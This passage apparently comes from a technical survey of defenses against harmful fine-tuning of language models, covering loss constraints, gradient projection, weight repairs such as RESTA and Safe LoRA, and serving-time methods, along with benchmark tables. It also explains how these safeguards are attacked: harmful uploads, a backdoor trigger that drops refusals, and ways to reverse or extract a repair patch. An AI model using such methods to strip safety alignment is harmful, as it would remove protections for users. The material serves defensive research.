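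The loss barely constrains tokens after the fifth, so an attacker might do better to keep the opening refusal and change what follows it. The survey describes a 2025 attack that teaches a model to refuse and then comply, but it doesn't report a test of that attack against Constrained-SFT.

Later work chooses the protected tokens by content instead of position. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares the token probabilities of an aligned model and its base version when answering harmful questions, and picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most. The tuning job then constrains those tokens. Making the list requires both checkpoints, which the researchers had because the developer of Qwen2.5-7B released both.

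### Restricting how the weights can move

An operator could freeze the weights thought to be responsible for refusals, but one early team found that this didn't prevent the damage, possibly because tuning changes other weights in ways that bypass the frozen ones. Others have since frozen whole layers or lowered the learning rate for the parts of the network that seem least robust.

SaLoRA, from 2024, lets the LoRA matrices learn freely but passes what they add to a layer's output through a fixed projection, which removes any part lying in the directions the aligned model uses for safety. For example, if safety occupied the first of two directions, a LoRA addition of (0.6, 1.1) would become (0, 1.1). Huang and colleagues report that the tests of SaLoRA used Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, so the results concern accidental damage more than attacks.

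AsFT penalizes movement in some directions instead of forbidding it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's, as LoX does, and treat the difference as the direction of safety. Tuning then minimizes

$$L_{\text{cust}}(w) + \lambda\,\|C_{\perp}\,\Delta W\|^2$$

where ΔW is the change made by tuning and C⊥ keeps only the part of it perpendicular to the safety direction. The customer's data can move the weights along that direction at no cost but pays for moving sideways. The method uses no refusals and no harmful examples.

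On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 1,000 examples from AGNews, AsFT had an average harmful score of 4.1 percent over five levels of harmful data. Ordinary tuning averaged 21.5 percent and SafeInstr 16.2 percent. Accuracy was about the same for all three.

The reasoning behind AsFT is less convincing than these numbers. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are almost exactly perpendicular to the safety direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. But random updates were nearly perpendicular to it too, at 0.0085, because almost any two directions are in a space with so many dimensions. The penalty therefore applies to nearly everything the model could learn, and AsFT may work mostly by keeping the weights from moving far.

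SafeGrad compares gradients at each step and removes only the part of the customer's gradient that works against safety. Let g_cust be the gradient of the customer's loss and g_align the gradient of a safety loss. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the customer's task makes the model less safe, and SafeGrad replaces the customer's gradient with

$$g'_{\text{cust}} = g_{\text{cust}} - \frac{g_{\text{cust}}\cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\|g_{\text{align}}\|^2}\;g_{\text{align}}$$

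If the dot product is zero or positive, the method leaves the gradient unchanged. In both cases it then updates the weights with g′_cust + ρ g_align, where ρ sets the importance of safety.

Suppose g_cust is (3, −4) and g_align is (0, 2). Their dot product is −8 and the squared length of g_align is 4, so SafeGrad adds 2 × (0, 2) to the customer's gradient, which leaves (3, 0). With ρ at 1, the final gradient is (3, 2). Adding the original gradients would have given (3, −2), and a step based on that would have increased the safety loss.

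SafeGrad also uses a different safety loss from SafeInstr and Lisa, which train the model to produce the particular words of a refusal. SafeGrad keeps a frozen copy of the aligned model and measures how far the tuned model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have drifted from the copy's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Comparing all the probabilities gives the model more information per example, so SafeGrad can work with few examples.

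SafeGrad's harmful score stayed between 3.3 and 4.4 percent in the experiment where SafeInstr and Lisa weakened as the harmful share rose. It used the same 100 safety examples, and its accuracy averaged 93.7 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for ordinary tuning.

The projection may explain only part of the protection, and much of it may come from training on the safety loss at every step. Yi and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02 for clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, the projection removes a component only 5 percent as long as the customer's gradient. The projection also can't detect a conflict with a kind of refusal that is missing from the safety examples.

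### Surgery: changing where the model's attention goes

Liu and colleagues add a term to the loss that depends on the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads put much of their attention on a single token, often the first in the text, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink. A head's sink value is the average attention that the other tokens give to the sink.

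Surgery measures each head's sink value on harmful answers and on refusals, then subtracts:

$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

If d is positive, head h attends to the sink more when it processes a harmful answer. During the tuning job, Surgery minimizes

$$L_{\text{cust}}(w) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\max(0,\ d_h)$$

where H is the set of all heads. A head with d of 0.03 adds to the loss, while a head with d of −0.03 adds nothing, so training pushes the heads toward zero or below. To compute this, the operator needs a batch of harmful answers and a batch of refusals at every step, besides the customer's data.

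The idea came from models tuned with Lisa, in which the number of heads with a positive difference rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the upload went from zero to half. To test whether this correlation was causal, the team switched off heads from each group. The paper contradicts itself about the result. Switching off positive heads increases harmfulness according to one sentence, but reduces it according to the figure's caption. The case for Surgery therefore depends more on its results than on this explanation.

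### Six ways to run the same job

The same paper compares several defenses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,000 customer examples and all the weights trained instead of LoRA. In the table, 10 percent of the examples are harmful except in the clean-data column, and the accuracy figures are for GSM8K.

| Method | Harmful score, clean GSM8K | Harmful score, GSM8K | Accuracy | Harmful score, SST2 | Hours |
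| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 15.1% | 27.6% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 0.19 |
| Lisa | 11.3% | 14.8% | 69.5% | 18.7% | 0.42 |
| Constrained-SFT | 13.5% | 17.6% | 67.6% | 29.3% | 0.28 |
| AsFT | 15.0% | 16.1% | 68.2% | 17.2% | 0.69 |
| SafeGrad | 13.1% | 18.5% | 65.3% | 16.1% | 1.47 |
| Surgery | 5.5% | 8.9% | 68.5% | 9.4% | 0.24 |

Surgery did best on safety and added little time. It also did best on two sets of harmful requests from other sources, scoring 9.5 percent on HarmBench and 13.0 percent on SorryBench (lower is better). Lisa, the next best on HarmBench, scored 20.8 percent. However, the attack data came from the same collection as the harmful answers that Surgery trains on.

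SafeGrad and Constrained-SFT look much weaker here than in their own papers. Their main results come from other models, and SafeGrad's experiments also used LoRA and a different judge. The aligned model also seems to have been less safe here before tuning. Even ordinary tuning at a tenth of the learning rate, which changes the model far less, gave a harmful score of 14.8 percent, so the aligned model was probably not much safer than that. Most of these methods try to keep the model as it was, and on GSM8K they mostly succeeded. Surgery trains the model to treat harmful answers and refusals differently, which may be how it got below the starting level.

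The learning rate matters as much for these defenses as it did for hardening. At ten times the usual rate, Surgery's harmful score rose to 23.3 percent and its accuracy fell to 6.2 percent, although ordinary tuning also collapsed. AsFT kept an accuracy of 71.7 percent at that rate but reached only 27.5 percent at the lowest rate, where ordinary tuning reached 47.7 percent. This would be expected if AsFT's penalty restrains weight changes in general. Surgery is also sensitive to its own setting, λ. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, raising λ from 300 to 500 nearly doubled the harmful score, from 11.3 to 22.2 percent.

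How much training time a method adds depends on how the operator trains. Lisa more than doubled the training time in this comparison but added only 8 percent in the original paper's tests with LoRA. Lisa's proximal term covers only the weights being trained, and LoRA trains very few.

### What the operator must control

An operator can use any of these defenses without having taken part in the original alignment run. The defenses differ in how much the operator must change the tuning job and in what resources it needs.

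| Defense | What the operator changes | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderation filter | The dataset | A moderation model |
| BDS | The weight of each example, and the loss | An alignment dataset |
| SafeInstr | The dataset | An alignment dataset |
| Lisa | The loss, and the order of training | An alignment dataset |
| Constrained-SFT | The loss | The aligned model's probabilities |
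| SaLoRA | The LoRA module | The aligned model, to compute the projection |
| AsFT | The loss | The base and aligned checkpoints |
| SafeGrad | The gradient, before the optimizer uses it | An alignment dataset and a reference copy of the aligned model |
| Surgery | The loss, with access to attention values | An alignment dataset and a harmful dataset |

A LoRA job doesn't need a separate reference copy of the aligned model. The aligned weights stay fixed beneath the added matrices, so the operator can recover the aligned model by switching those matrices off. For Constrained-SFT, the operator can also compute the aligned model's probabilities once, before training begins, because the target answers don't change. AsFT has the most awkward requirement for a host because it also needs the base model from before alignment, which the host can't get if the developer published only the chat version.

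An operator could use a filter or SafeInstr with almost any training software, since both only edit the training data file before training starts. The other methods require the operator to modify the training code, which it can't do if the service lets customers write their own training loop.

The published tests of these defenses use supervised tuning. The survey's table lists Constrained-SFT under reinforcement learning, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* tests it with supervised tuning and derives its loss mathematically from a reinforcement-learning objective that penalizes drift from the aligned model. The Lisa paper lists as a limitation that the method extends poorly to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

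This gap matters in practice because OpenAI has offered reinforcement fine-tuning since December 2024, and the survey lists two studies from autumn 2025 in which such training made models less safe. In a reinforcement job, the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards some of them. There are no target answers, so a filter can check only the prompts and the rule, and Constrained-SFT has no fixed answer opening to protect. SafeGrad's projection could in principle work on any gradient, including one from a reward, but an operator would need to test it on a reinforcement job before relying on it there.

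## Repairing the weights after tuning

Repair starts from a model that has already been tuned, so whoever runs it needs no control over the tuning job. In principle, it can be applied after any kind of tuning, including reinforcement tuning, which few researchers have tried to protect from misuse.

Most repairs work on the customer's update, U, which is the tuned weights minus the aligned weights in each layer. U contains both what the model learned about the customer's task and whatever weakened its refusals, and it is difficult to remove the latter without also losing some of the former.

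### RESTA: adding a safety direction

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, assume that tuning pushes a model some distance against a "safety direction" V. Their method, RESTA, adds some of that direction back:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma V, \qquad V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

If tuning moved the weights by −λV in addition to the useful changes, adding γV to repair them leaves a shift of −(λ − γ)V. The shift disappears only when γ equals λ, but λ is unknown and differs between tuning jobs. Bhardwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.5 throughout.

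Using the base checkpoint as the unaligned model, as LoX does, would mix helpfulness training into V. The researchers therefore made an unaligned model by training the aligned one on 100 harmful examples.

They tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets, covering code, mathematics and general instructions in three languages. With LoRA, the average share of harmful answers to 550 test questions rose from 2.2 to 33.6 percent, and RESTA lowered it to 13.2 percent. When they trained all the weights, RESTA lowered the share from 22.2 to 4.7 percent. No task score fell by more than about 1.2 points. The 100 questions used to compute V came from the same 550, which makes these results look better, but RESTA also cut the LoRA models' average on a separate set of questions from 18.2 to 5.9 percent.

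### Safe LoRA: projecting the customer's update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use a similar V but change the customer's update instead of adding to it. They usually take the base checkpoint as the unaligned model. The procedure treats each layer separately:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned weights to get V.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
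3. Multiply the customer's update by C. The result, CU, is the update's projection onto the directions in which alignment changed the layer.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between U and CU.
5. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace U with CU. Otherwise leave the layer alone.
6. Add the resulting update to the aligned weights.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, the safety direction is (1, 0) and the customer's update is (0.3, 0.4). Projecting the update onto the safety direction gives (0.3, 0). The dot product of the original and projected updates is 0.09 and their lengths are 0.5 and 0.3, so their cosine similarity is 0.09/0.15, or 0.6. The rule replaces the update with (0.3, 0) if the threshold is 0.7, but changes nothing if it is 0.5.

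The projection discards the 0.4, which was the larger part of what the model had learned. If that part taught the model to sort the customer's complaints, the repaired model loses that ability. RESTA with γ at 0.5 would instead produce (0.8, 0.4), which keeps the 0.4 but moves the model along the safety direction whether or not the change was necessary.

The example also shows a weakness in the rule. An update of (−0.3, 0.4) moves the model away from safety, but its projection is (−0.3, 0) and the similarity is still 0.6. Safe LoRA would then remove the sideways part and keep the part that works against safety. The similarity score measures how much of an update lies outside the directions that alignment used, not how much harm the update does.

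Real layers have thousands of directions, and C scales each one in proportion to the square of the change that alignment made there. Hsu and colleagues chose this formula as a faster substitute for an exact projection. If alignment had changed a square weight matrix in every direction, an exact projection would leave all updates unchanged, so the unequal scaling may be an important part of the method.

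In the results below, the harmful column gives the share of harmful test requests that the model answered without using any phrase from a list of refusals. The task is summarizing conversations.

| Model and tuning data | Harmful, no defense | Harmful, Safe LoRA | Task score, no defense | Task score, Safe LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% | No task | No task |
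| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same mixture | 20.6% | 10.3% | 49.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries only | 7.3% | 7.0% | 49.0 | 47.6 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers projected every layer and could discard most of the update with no customer task to preserve. The second row is a fairer test. There they set τ to 0.35 and projected 7 layers, about 11 percent of those LoRA had changed. For Llama-3, they had to project about 35 percent. In the last row, where the customer's data was clean, projection lowered task performance by 1.4 points and barely improved safety.

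### SafeMERGE: mixing in layers from a safer model

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep Safe LoRA's similarity test but respond to it differently. They first train a separate "safe" model by tuning the aligned checkpoint on up to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers. If a layer of the customer's model falls below the threshold, they mix its update with the safe model's update S for the same layer:

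$$U_{\text{merged}} = \alpha U + (1 - \alpha) S$$

With α at 0.7 and S at (0.5, 0), the earlier update of (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.36, 0.28). The customer keeps 70 percent of the part perpendicular to S instead of losing all of it. The best thresholds were usually between 0.6 and 0.8. One safe model can serve every customer who starts from the same checkpoint.

Djuhera and colleagues compared the three repairs on models tuned for school mathematics (GSM8K). The "harmful" column is the share of unsafe answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

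| | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B harmful | Qwen-2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned checkpoint | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Tuned, no repair | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

On Qwen-2.5, RESTA erased nearly all of the 22 points the customer had gained from tuning. SafeMERGE left both models safer than the aligned checkpoints they started from, presumably because the safe model had extra refusal training. The tuning data contained nothing harmful, so the table shows how well these methods repair accidental damage, not damage from attacks.

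SafeMERGE had a smaller lead in another team's test. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors in *SafeTune*, a software library from Lexsi Labs. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. SafeMERGE raised it back to 72.0 percent, and RESTA to only 60.0 percent. RESTA also cut accuracy on medical exam questions from 50.6 to 46.5 percent, while SafeMERGE raised it slightly. Simply adding a safety direction, scaled by 0.2, matched SafeMERGE on refusals. Adding the direction at full strength left a model that refused only 13.5 percent of harmful requests and answered only 20.7 percent of the medical questions correctly.

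Whoever makes the repair therefore has to find the right strength by measuring both safety and performance on the customer's task. A bank repairing its own model would have a test for the task, but a host may not have one unless the customer supplies it.

Seth and colleagues also cite a 2025 study whose findings contradict the premise behind these methods. In that study, the weight changes responsible for safety and for ability didn't separate neatly into different directions. If so, any repair that removes or adds whole directions will sometimes make the model worse at the customer's task.

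### Antidote: setting weights to zero

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, don't use a safety direction at all. They look for the individual weights that matter most when the model produces harmful answers, and delete them. (AntiDote, with a capital D, is an unrelated method that uses adversarial training.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a harmful dataset through the tuned model. The paper uses 2,000 examples.
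2. Score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal that reaches it, then averaging over the examples.
3. Select the highest-scoring weights, up to a fixed share of the total.
4. Set them to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking models by removing unimportant weights. For weight j it is

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j|\,\|X_j\|$$

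where D is the harmful dataset and X_j is the input to that weight when the model processes example X. A weight of 0.5 with an input of strength 2 scores 1.0, while a weight of −0.8 with an input of strength 0.5 scores 0.4, so Antidote would delete the smaller weight first.

A weight that matters for harmful answers may matter just as much for harmless ones. On a sentiment-labeling task (SST2), increasing the share of deleted weights from 1 to 10 percent lowered the harmful score from 73.6 to 64.6 percent and accuracy from about 95 to 93 percent. Deleting 25 percent lowered the harmful score to 57.0 percent, but accuracy dropped to 80 percent.

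Huang and colleagues' main argument for Antidote is that earlier-stage defenses fail when the tuning job uses a high learning rate or many epochs, and that a repair shouldn't depend on either. To test this, they aligned Llama-2-7B themselves and tuned it on 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K. Each table cell gives the harmful score, then the accuracy. The first five rows use 20 epochs, and the last three use a learning rate of 0.0001.

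| Setting | No defense | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate 0.0000001 | 52.8% / 4.3% | 46.5% / 1.8% | 52.3% / 4.0% | 53.5% / 4.1% |
| Rate 0.000001 | 70.3% / 14.0% | 66.0% / 10.9% | 55.0% / 5.7% | 61.8% / 11.2% |
| Rate 0.00001 | 80.1% / 23.1% | 79.4% / 25.5% | 64.4% / 13.6% | 65.6% / 17.5% |
| Rate 0.0001 | 77.8% / 21.9% | 80.6% / 24.2% | 73.2% / 21.9% | 65.3% / 16.1% |
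| Rate 0.001 | 79.8% / 23.3% | 77.5% / 25.8% | 77.3% / 24.7% | 68.8% / 20.4% |
| 1 epoch | 76.5% / 21.0% | 75.8% / 20.4% | 55.4% / 4.5% | 61.5% / 13.6% |
| 10 epochs | 79.9% / 26.5% | 79.6% / 25.1% | 71.5% / 21.7% | 66.6% / 19.8% |
| 40 epochs | 78.7% / 24.6% | 80.4% / 22.6% | 75.0% / 24.4% | 63.6% / 13.9% |

The first half of the claim holds for these defenses. Lisa's harmful score climbs from about 52 to 77 percent as the learning rate rises, and Vaccine helps only at the two lowest rates. Operators can't solve this by keeping the rate very low, because the model then learns almost no mathematics.

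The second half is only partly true. Antidote's harmful score is 53.5 percent at the lowest rate and stays between 65 and 69 percent at the three highest. The number of epochs makes less difference. At 40 epochs the score even improves, but the repaired model has lost 10.7 of its 24.6 points of accuracy.

Even where Antidote is stable, about two thirds of the answers are still harmful. Much of that harm seems to come from the starting model, since the undefended model already scored 52.8 percent at a learning rate too low to teach it much. Compared with that baseline, tuning at a rate of 0.0001 added 25 points of harm, and Antidote removed half of them. Training less has a similar effect. An undefended model tuned at 0.000001 scored 70.3 percent for harm and 14.0 for accuracy, only slightly worse on both than the repaired model at 0.0001.

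The harmful dataset, which Huang and colleagues call necessary, makes little difference. When they scored the weights with harmful examples, the harmful score averaged 67.4 percent over four levels of poisoning, compared with 68.0 percent using the customer's own upload and 68.5 percent using purely benign data. In another test, Antidote used no data and just deleted the largest weights. The harmful score was 72.1 percent, compared with 69.3 percent using 1,000 harmful examples. Undefended models in the paper's default set-up scored about 79 percent. Most of the benefit may therefore come from deleting large weights of any kind, which would also explain the lost accuracy.

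### TRACE: training the repair in advance

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety patch instead of computing one by subtraction. It starts with a copy of the aligned model and repeats two steps. First it trains the copy briefly on harmful and ordinary examples, as a malicious customer might. Then it freezes the copy and trains the patch on refusals and ordinary examples, so that the damaged model refuses harmful requests and still does its other work when the patch is added. The copy becomes more damaged with every round, so the patch has to work on both lightly and heavily damaged models.

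The finished patch is a set of LoRA matrices. The provider adds it to every model that customers tune from the same checkpoint, which takes about half a second and needs no adjustment for individual customers.

In the hardest test, a customer trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful examples. Afterward, 11 percent of the model's answers were safe without a repair, compared with 8 percent with RESTA, 23 percent with Safe LoRA and 100 percent with TRACE. On Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, the figures were 2, 3, 38 and 100 percent, in the same order. Across all the tests, TRACE kept task performance within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's.

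Older repairs could do better on safety, but they made the model much worse at the customer's task. When the upload mixed harmful examples with conversation summaries, Safe LoRA brought Llama back to 83 percent safe answers, but its summary score fell from 47 to 8. If every customer gets the same repair strength, a setting that makes a malicious customer's model safer can also damage an honest customer's model. Turning up RESTA's strength raised the malicious customer's model from 10.5 to 74.4 percent safe answers, but the same setting reduced the honest customer's summary score from 50.4 to 6.3.

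The paper also tests Antidote's argument about training settings on other repairs, varying the fine-tuning from 5 to 30 epochs. TRACE never fell below 98.7 percent safe answers. But on one dataset, a repair that briefly retrains the model on safety examples fell from 36 to 23 percent as the epochs increased, while Safe Delta, which trims the customer's update, rose from 44 to 83 percent. A repair applied after tuning can therefore still depend on the training settings.

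TRACE's developers reported its results themselves, and the 100 percent figure does not mean the problem is solved. The utility tests covered summaries, database queries and mathematics, so they would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless questions about poisons or fraud. Li and colleagues leave such borderline cases, and attacks designed with knowledge of the patch, to future work.

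### What a repair needs besides the tuned weights

Of the groups of defenses, repair comes closest to being usable by anyone with released weights, but all five methods need something besides the tuned model.

| Repair | Other weights | Data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RESTA | Aligned checkpoint | 100 harmful examples, to make the unaligned model |
| Safe LoRA | Aligned checkpoint, and a base checkpoint or other unaligned model | None if the base checkpoint is available |
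| SafeMERGE | The same as Safe LoRA | Harmful requests with safe answers, to train the safe model |
| Antidote | None | A harmful dataset, though other data worked almost as well |
| TRACE | Aligned checkpoint | Harmful examples, refusals and ordinary examples |

Hsu and colleagues describe Safe LoRA as needing no data because, they say, most open models come in both base and chat versions. For a model released only in its chat version, they suggest the same approach as RESTA, which is to tune a copy on a few harmful examples and use that as the unaligned model. In their tests on Llama-2, using this copy gave results extremely close to those from using the base model. Safe LoRA can therefore still be used when a developer withholds the base checkpoint, but the person doing the repair needs a small harmful dataset and enough hardware to tune the model once.

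The aligned checkpoint must be the exact release that was tuned. If a host tunes a model for a bank and delivers only the combined weights, the bank needs to know which release the host started from to calculate the update. The host can avoid this problem by delivering the LoRA matrices as a separate file.

Computing power is rarely an obstacle. SafeMERGE's merging step runs without a GPU, and Antidote's pruning took about 2.4 minutes. *Q-realign* (2026) builds the repair into quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. It repaired a 7-billion-parameter model within 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Many companies already quantize models before serving them, so they could add this repair without returning to the training software.

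The developer, a host or the customer can all run these methods on an open-weight model. At a closed vendor only the vendor can.

### Declining or reversing a repair

A customer who tunes a model on their own hardware and wants it to stay harmful won't repair it. A host can repair the model before handing it over, but the customer may be able to undo the repair.

Adding a vector to the weights is the easiest repair to reverse. Someone who knows RESTA's vector V and strength γ can subtract γV and recover the tuned weights exactly, apart from rounding. TRACE's patch is secret, but the provider adds the same one to every model. If the provider delivered weights, a customer could order a tuning job on a handful of harmless examples, subtract the public aligned checkpoint from the result and get something close to the patch. The customer could then subtract it from any other delivered model.

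Safe LoRA and Antidote destroy information, so the customer can't reverse them by arithmetic. Given an update of (0.3, 0), for example, the customer can't tell that the second number used to be 0.4. But the customer can still retrain the public checkpoint or the repaired model, as with other defenses on open weights.

TRACE avoids these problems by assuming that the provider keeps the tuned weights and the patch private and serves the model only through an API. The provider can then repair every model, and the customer cannot skip the repair. But the customer still chooses the data, and often the learning rate and number of epochs, and could look for a combination that leaves the model harmful after the repair. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may find a way around it.

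## Defenses that do not fit a single stage

Most repairs work on a model that someone else has tuned. Some methods that Huang and colleagues list as post-fine-tuning defenses, such as Security Vectors and Panacea, also change the model after tuning, but only the party that ran the tuning job can use them. Other defenses depend on the prompt at serving time or combine work from two stages.

### Security Vectors and Panacea: repairs that begin during tuning

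Security Vectors, from November 2023, relies on the fact that a model learns little from an example it already predicts well. With the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the target token, the gradient with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. For a token in a harmful answer, the gradient has size 0.95 if p is 5 percent, but only 0.05 if p is already 95 percent, in which case the example hardly changes the weights.

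In outline, the operator uses this as follows:

1. Before the customer's job, train a set of added weights v, the security vector, on a harmful dataset. With v added, the aligned model w complies with harmful requests.
2. Insert v, hold it fixed, and train an update u on the customer's data. Harmful examples in the upload now have a low loss, so u learns little from them.
3. Remove v and serve w + u.

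Removing v is the only step of Security Vectors that happens after tuning, and it achieves nothing unless v was present during tuning. The defense therefore requires control of the tuning job. If a host tunes a model without v and delivers it to a bank, the model has already learned from any harmful examples and contains no v to remove. The bank could train its own vector and subtract part of it from the weights, but that would be RESTA, which requires the tuned weights. RESTA's safety direction is this kind of vector with the sign reversed.

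The model is unsafe by design while v is in place, so a service that lets customers use checkpoints saved partway through a job would have to remove v from those as well.

According to Huang and colleagues, the method's designers tested it on openly harmful data and on "obedient agent" examples. The obedient agent examples look harder to defend against, because a vector trained on harmful answers doesn't necessarily help the model predict harmless ones.

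Panacea, from January 2025, looks for a change to the weights that makes the model as bad as possible at producing harmful answers. If h is the harmful loss and ρ limits the size of the change ε, the search is roughly

$$\max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho}\ h(w + \varepsilon)$$

For a small change ε, the harmful loss rises most when ε is a step of length ρ in the direction of the harmful gradient. If that gradient is (3, 4) and ρ is 0.1, then ε is (0.06, 0.08) and the harmful loss rises by about 0.5. Panacea adds a step like this to reverse an attack, whereas Booster subtracts one to simulate an attack.

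Panacea optimizes ε while the model is training on the customer's data, and the operator adds it once training ends. A company that receives a model tuned without Panacea therefore can't use the method as published, though it could compute a similar step from the finished weights if it had a harmful dataset.

### Backdoor Enhanced Alignment and PTST: defenses that depend on the serving prompt

In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained a model to drop its refusals when it saw three nonsense words. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, or BEA, uses the same kind of trigger to switch refusals on. Li and colleagues, who call it BackdoorAlign in their survey of fine-tuning security, describe the procedure:

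1. The provider generates a secret prefix of 150 random tokens.
2. It attaches the prefix to a few harmful requests paired with safe answers, and mixes these into the customer's upload.
3. It tunes the model on the mixture, which teaches the model to associate the prefix with safe answers.
4. At serving time, it puts the same prefix in front of every user's input.

They report that 11 prefixed examples restored safety almost to its original level, with practically no loss of performance on the customer's task. The prefix consists of random tokens because users could guess a meaningful phrase more easily. A user who knew the prefix could upload examples that pair it with harmful answers to try to break its association with safe ones.

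Huang and colleagues classify BEA as a fine-tuning-stage defense, but the provider must also add its secret prefix to every request after training. A 150-token prefix makes each request longer, although a server could save much of the extra work by processing the prefix once and storing the result. A provider that hands over the tuned weights must also reveal the prefix.

PTST ("Pure Tuning, Safe Testing") requires no secret. Whoever prepares the tuning job leaves safety instructions out of the training prompts, and whoever serves the model adds them to its prompt. For example, a bank could train a model on only complaints and department names, then serve it with a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests. One plausible reason this helps is that the model learns new behavior under the training prompt and keeps more of its old behavior under a different one.

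According to Huang and colleagues, PTST's designers tested it by tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless GSM8K examples, so the evidence is mainly about accidental damage.

PTST doesn't require access to the weights, an alignment dataset or any change to the loss, so a closed vendor's customer could use it if the service lets customers write the system prompts. But when a host tunes the model and a bank serves it, the two have to coordinate their prompts.

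### Antibody: hardening followed by reweighting

Antibody, the 2026 method from Nguyen and colleagues, works in both the alignment run and the customer's tuning job. In the alignment run, it minimizes

$$f(w) + \lambda_t\,S(w) + \lambda_{\text{ref}}\,R(w')$$

Here f is the alignment loss. S, the sharpness, is the largest drop in harmful loss that an attacker could get by moving the weights a distance of at most ρ:

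$$S(w) = h(w) - \min_{\|\phi - w\| \le \rho} h(\phi)$$

Finding the exact minimum would be too expensive, so Antibody estimates it with a single step down the harmful gradient. This makes S the same penalty as in Booster. Booster multiplies the penalty by a fixed λ, while Antibody recalculates λ at every update:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a - \nabla S\cdot\nabla f}{\|\nabla S\|^2}\right)$$

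The number a sets how much progress each update must make toward a flatter harmful loss. Suppose a is 1, ∇S is (0, 2) and ∇f is (3, −1). The dot product of the two gradients is −2, so λ is (1 + 2)/4, or 0.75. The combined gradient is then (3, 0.5), and its dot product with ∇S is 1, as required. If ∇f were (3, 1), ordinary alignment would already make enough progress, so λ would be zero.

The last term, R, is the loss on generic refusals, computed at w′, the weights after a simulated harmful step. Minimizing R trains the model to keep favoring refusals after some harmful fine-tuning. The next part of the method depends on this.

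During the customer's job, Antibody gives each example in a batch a score:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)}$$

This compares the probability of the customer's answer with the probability of a generic refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request." The example's share of the update is

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how even the shares are. Take a batch of three with scores of 2, 2 and −1, and set τ to 1. The two examples with high scores each get 49 percent of the update and the other gets about 2 percent. In ordinary tuning, each would count for a third. Antibody recalculates the scores as training proceeds. Harmless examples tend to gain weight as the model learns the task, while harmful ones stay low as long as the model still prefers to refuse them.

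Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on Llama-2-7B, usually with 1,000 customer examples, of which 20 percent were harmful. The AlpacaEval column comes from one run on 700 examples, and the other columns are averages over three runs.

| Method | Harmful score, SST2 | Harmful score, AGNews | Harmful score, GSM8K | Harmful score, AlpacaEval | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
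| Ordinary alignment and tuning | 36.3% | 34.6% | 23.9% | 39.5% | 62.6% |
| Vaccine | 44.2% | 39.7% | 23.6% | 55.9% | 60.0% |
| Lisa | 22.9% | 20.9% | 5.9% | 11.4% | 61.0% |
| Booster | 14.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 36.9% | 65.2% |
| Antibody | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 24.2% | 63.5% |

On three of the four tasks, Antibody nearly eliminated harmful answers while keeping accuracy at least as high as ordinary fine-tuning did. It did much worse on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, where Booster was also weak and Lisa was safer.

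On GSM8K, Antibody's harmful score was 0.6 percent with Qwen2-7B and 0.9 percent with Gemma2-9B. On Llama-2-7B, Antibody's score stayed below 1.3 percent as the harmful share of the uploaded data rose from zero to 25 percent, while Booster's climbed to 13.5 percent. Antibody's score also stayed below 10 percent when fine-tuning ran for 10 to 100 epochs, but it rose significantly once the learning rate reached 0.0001.

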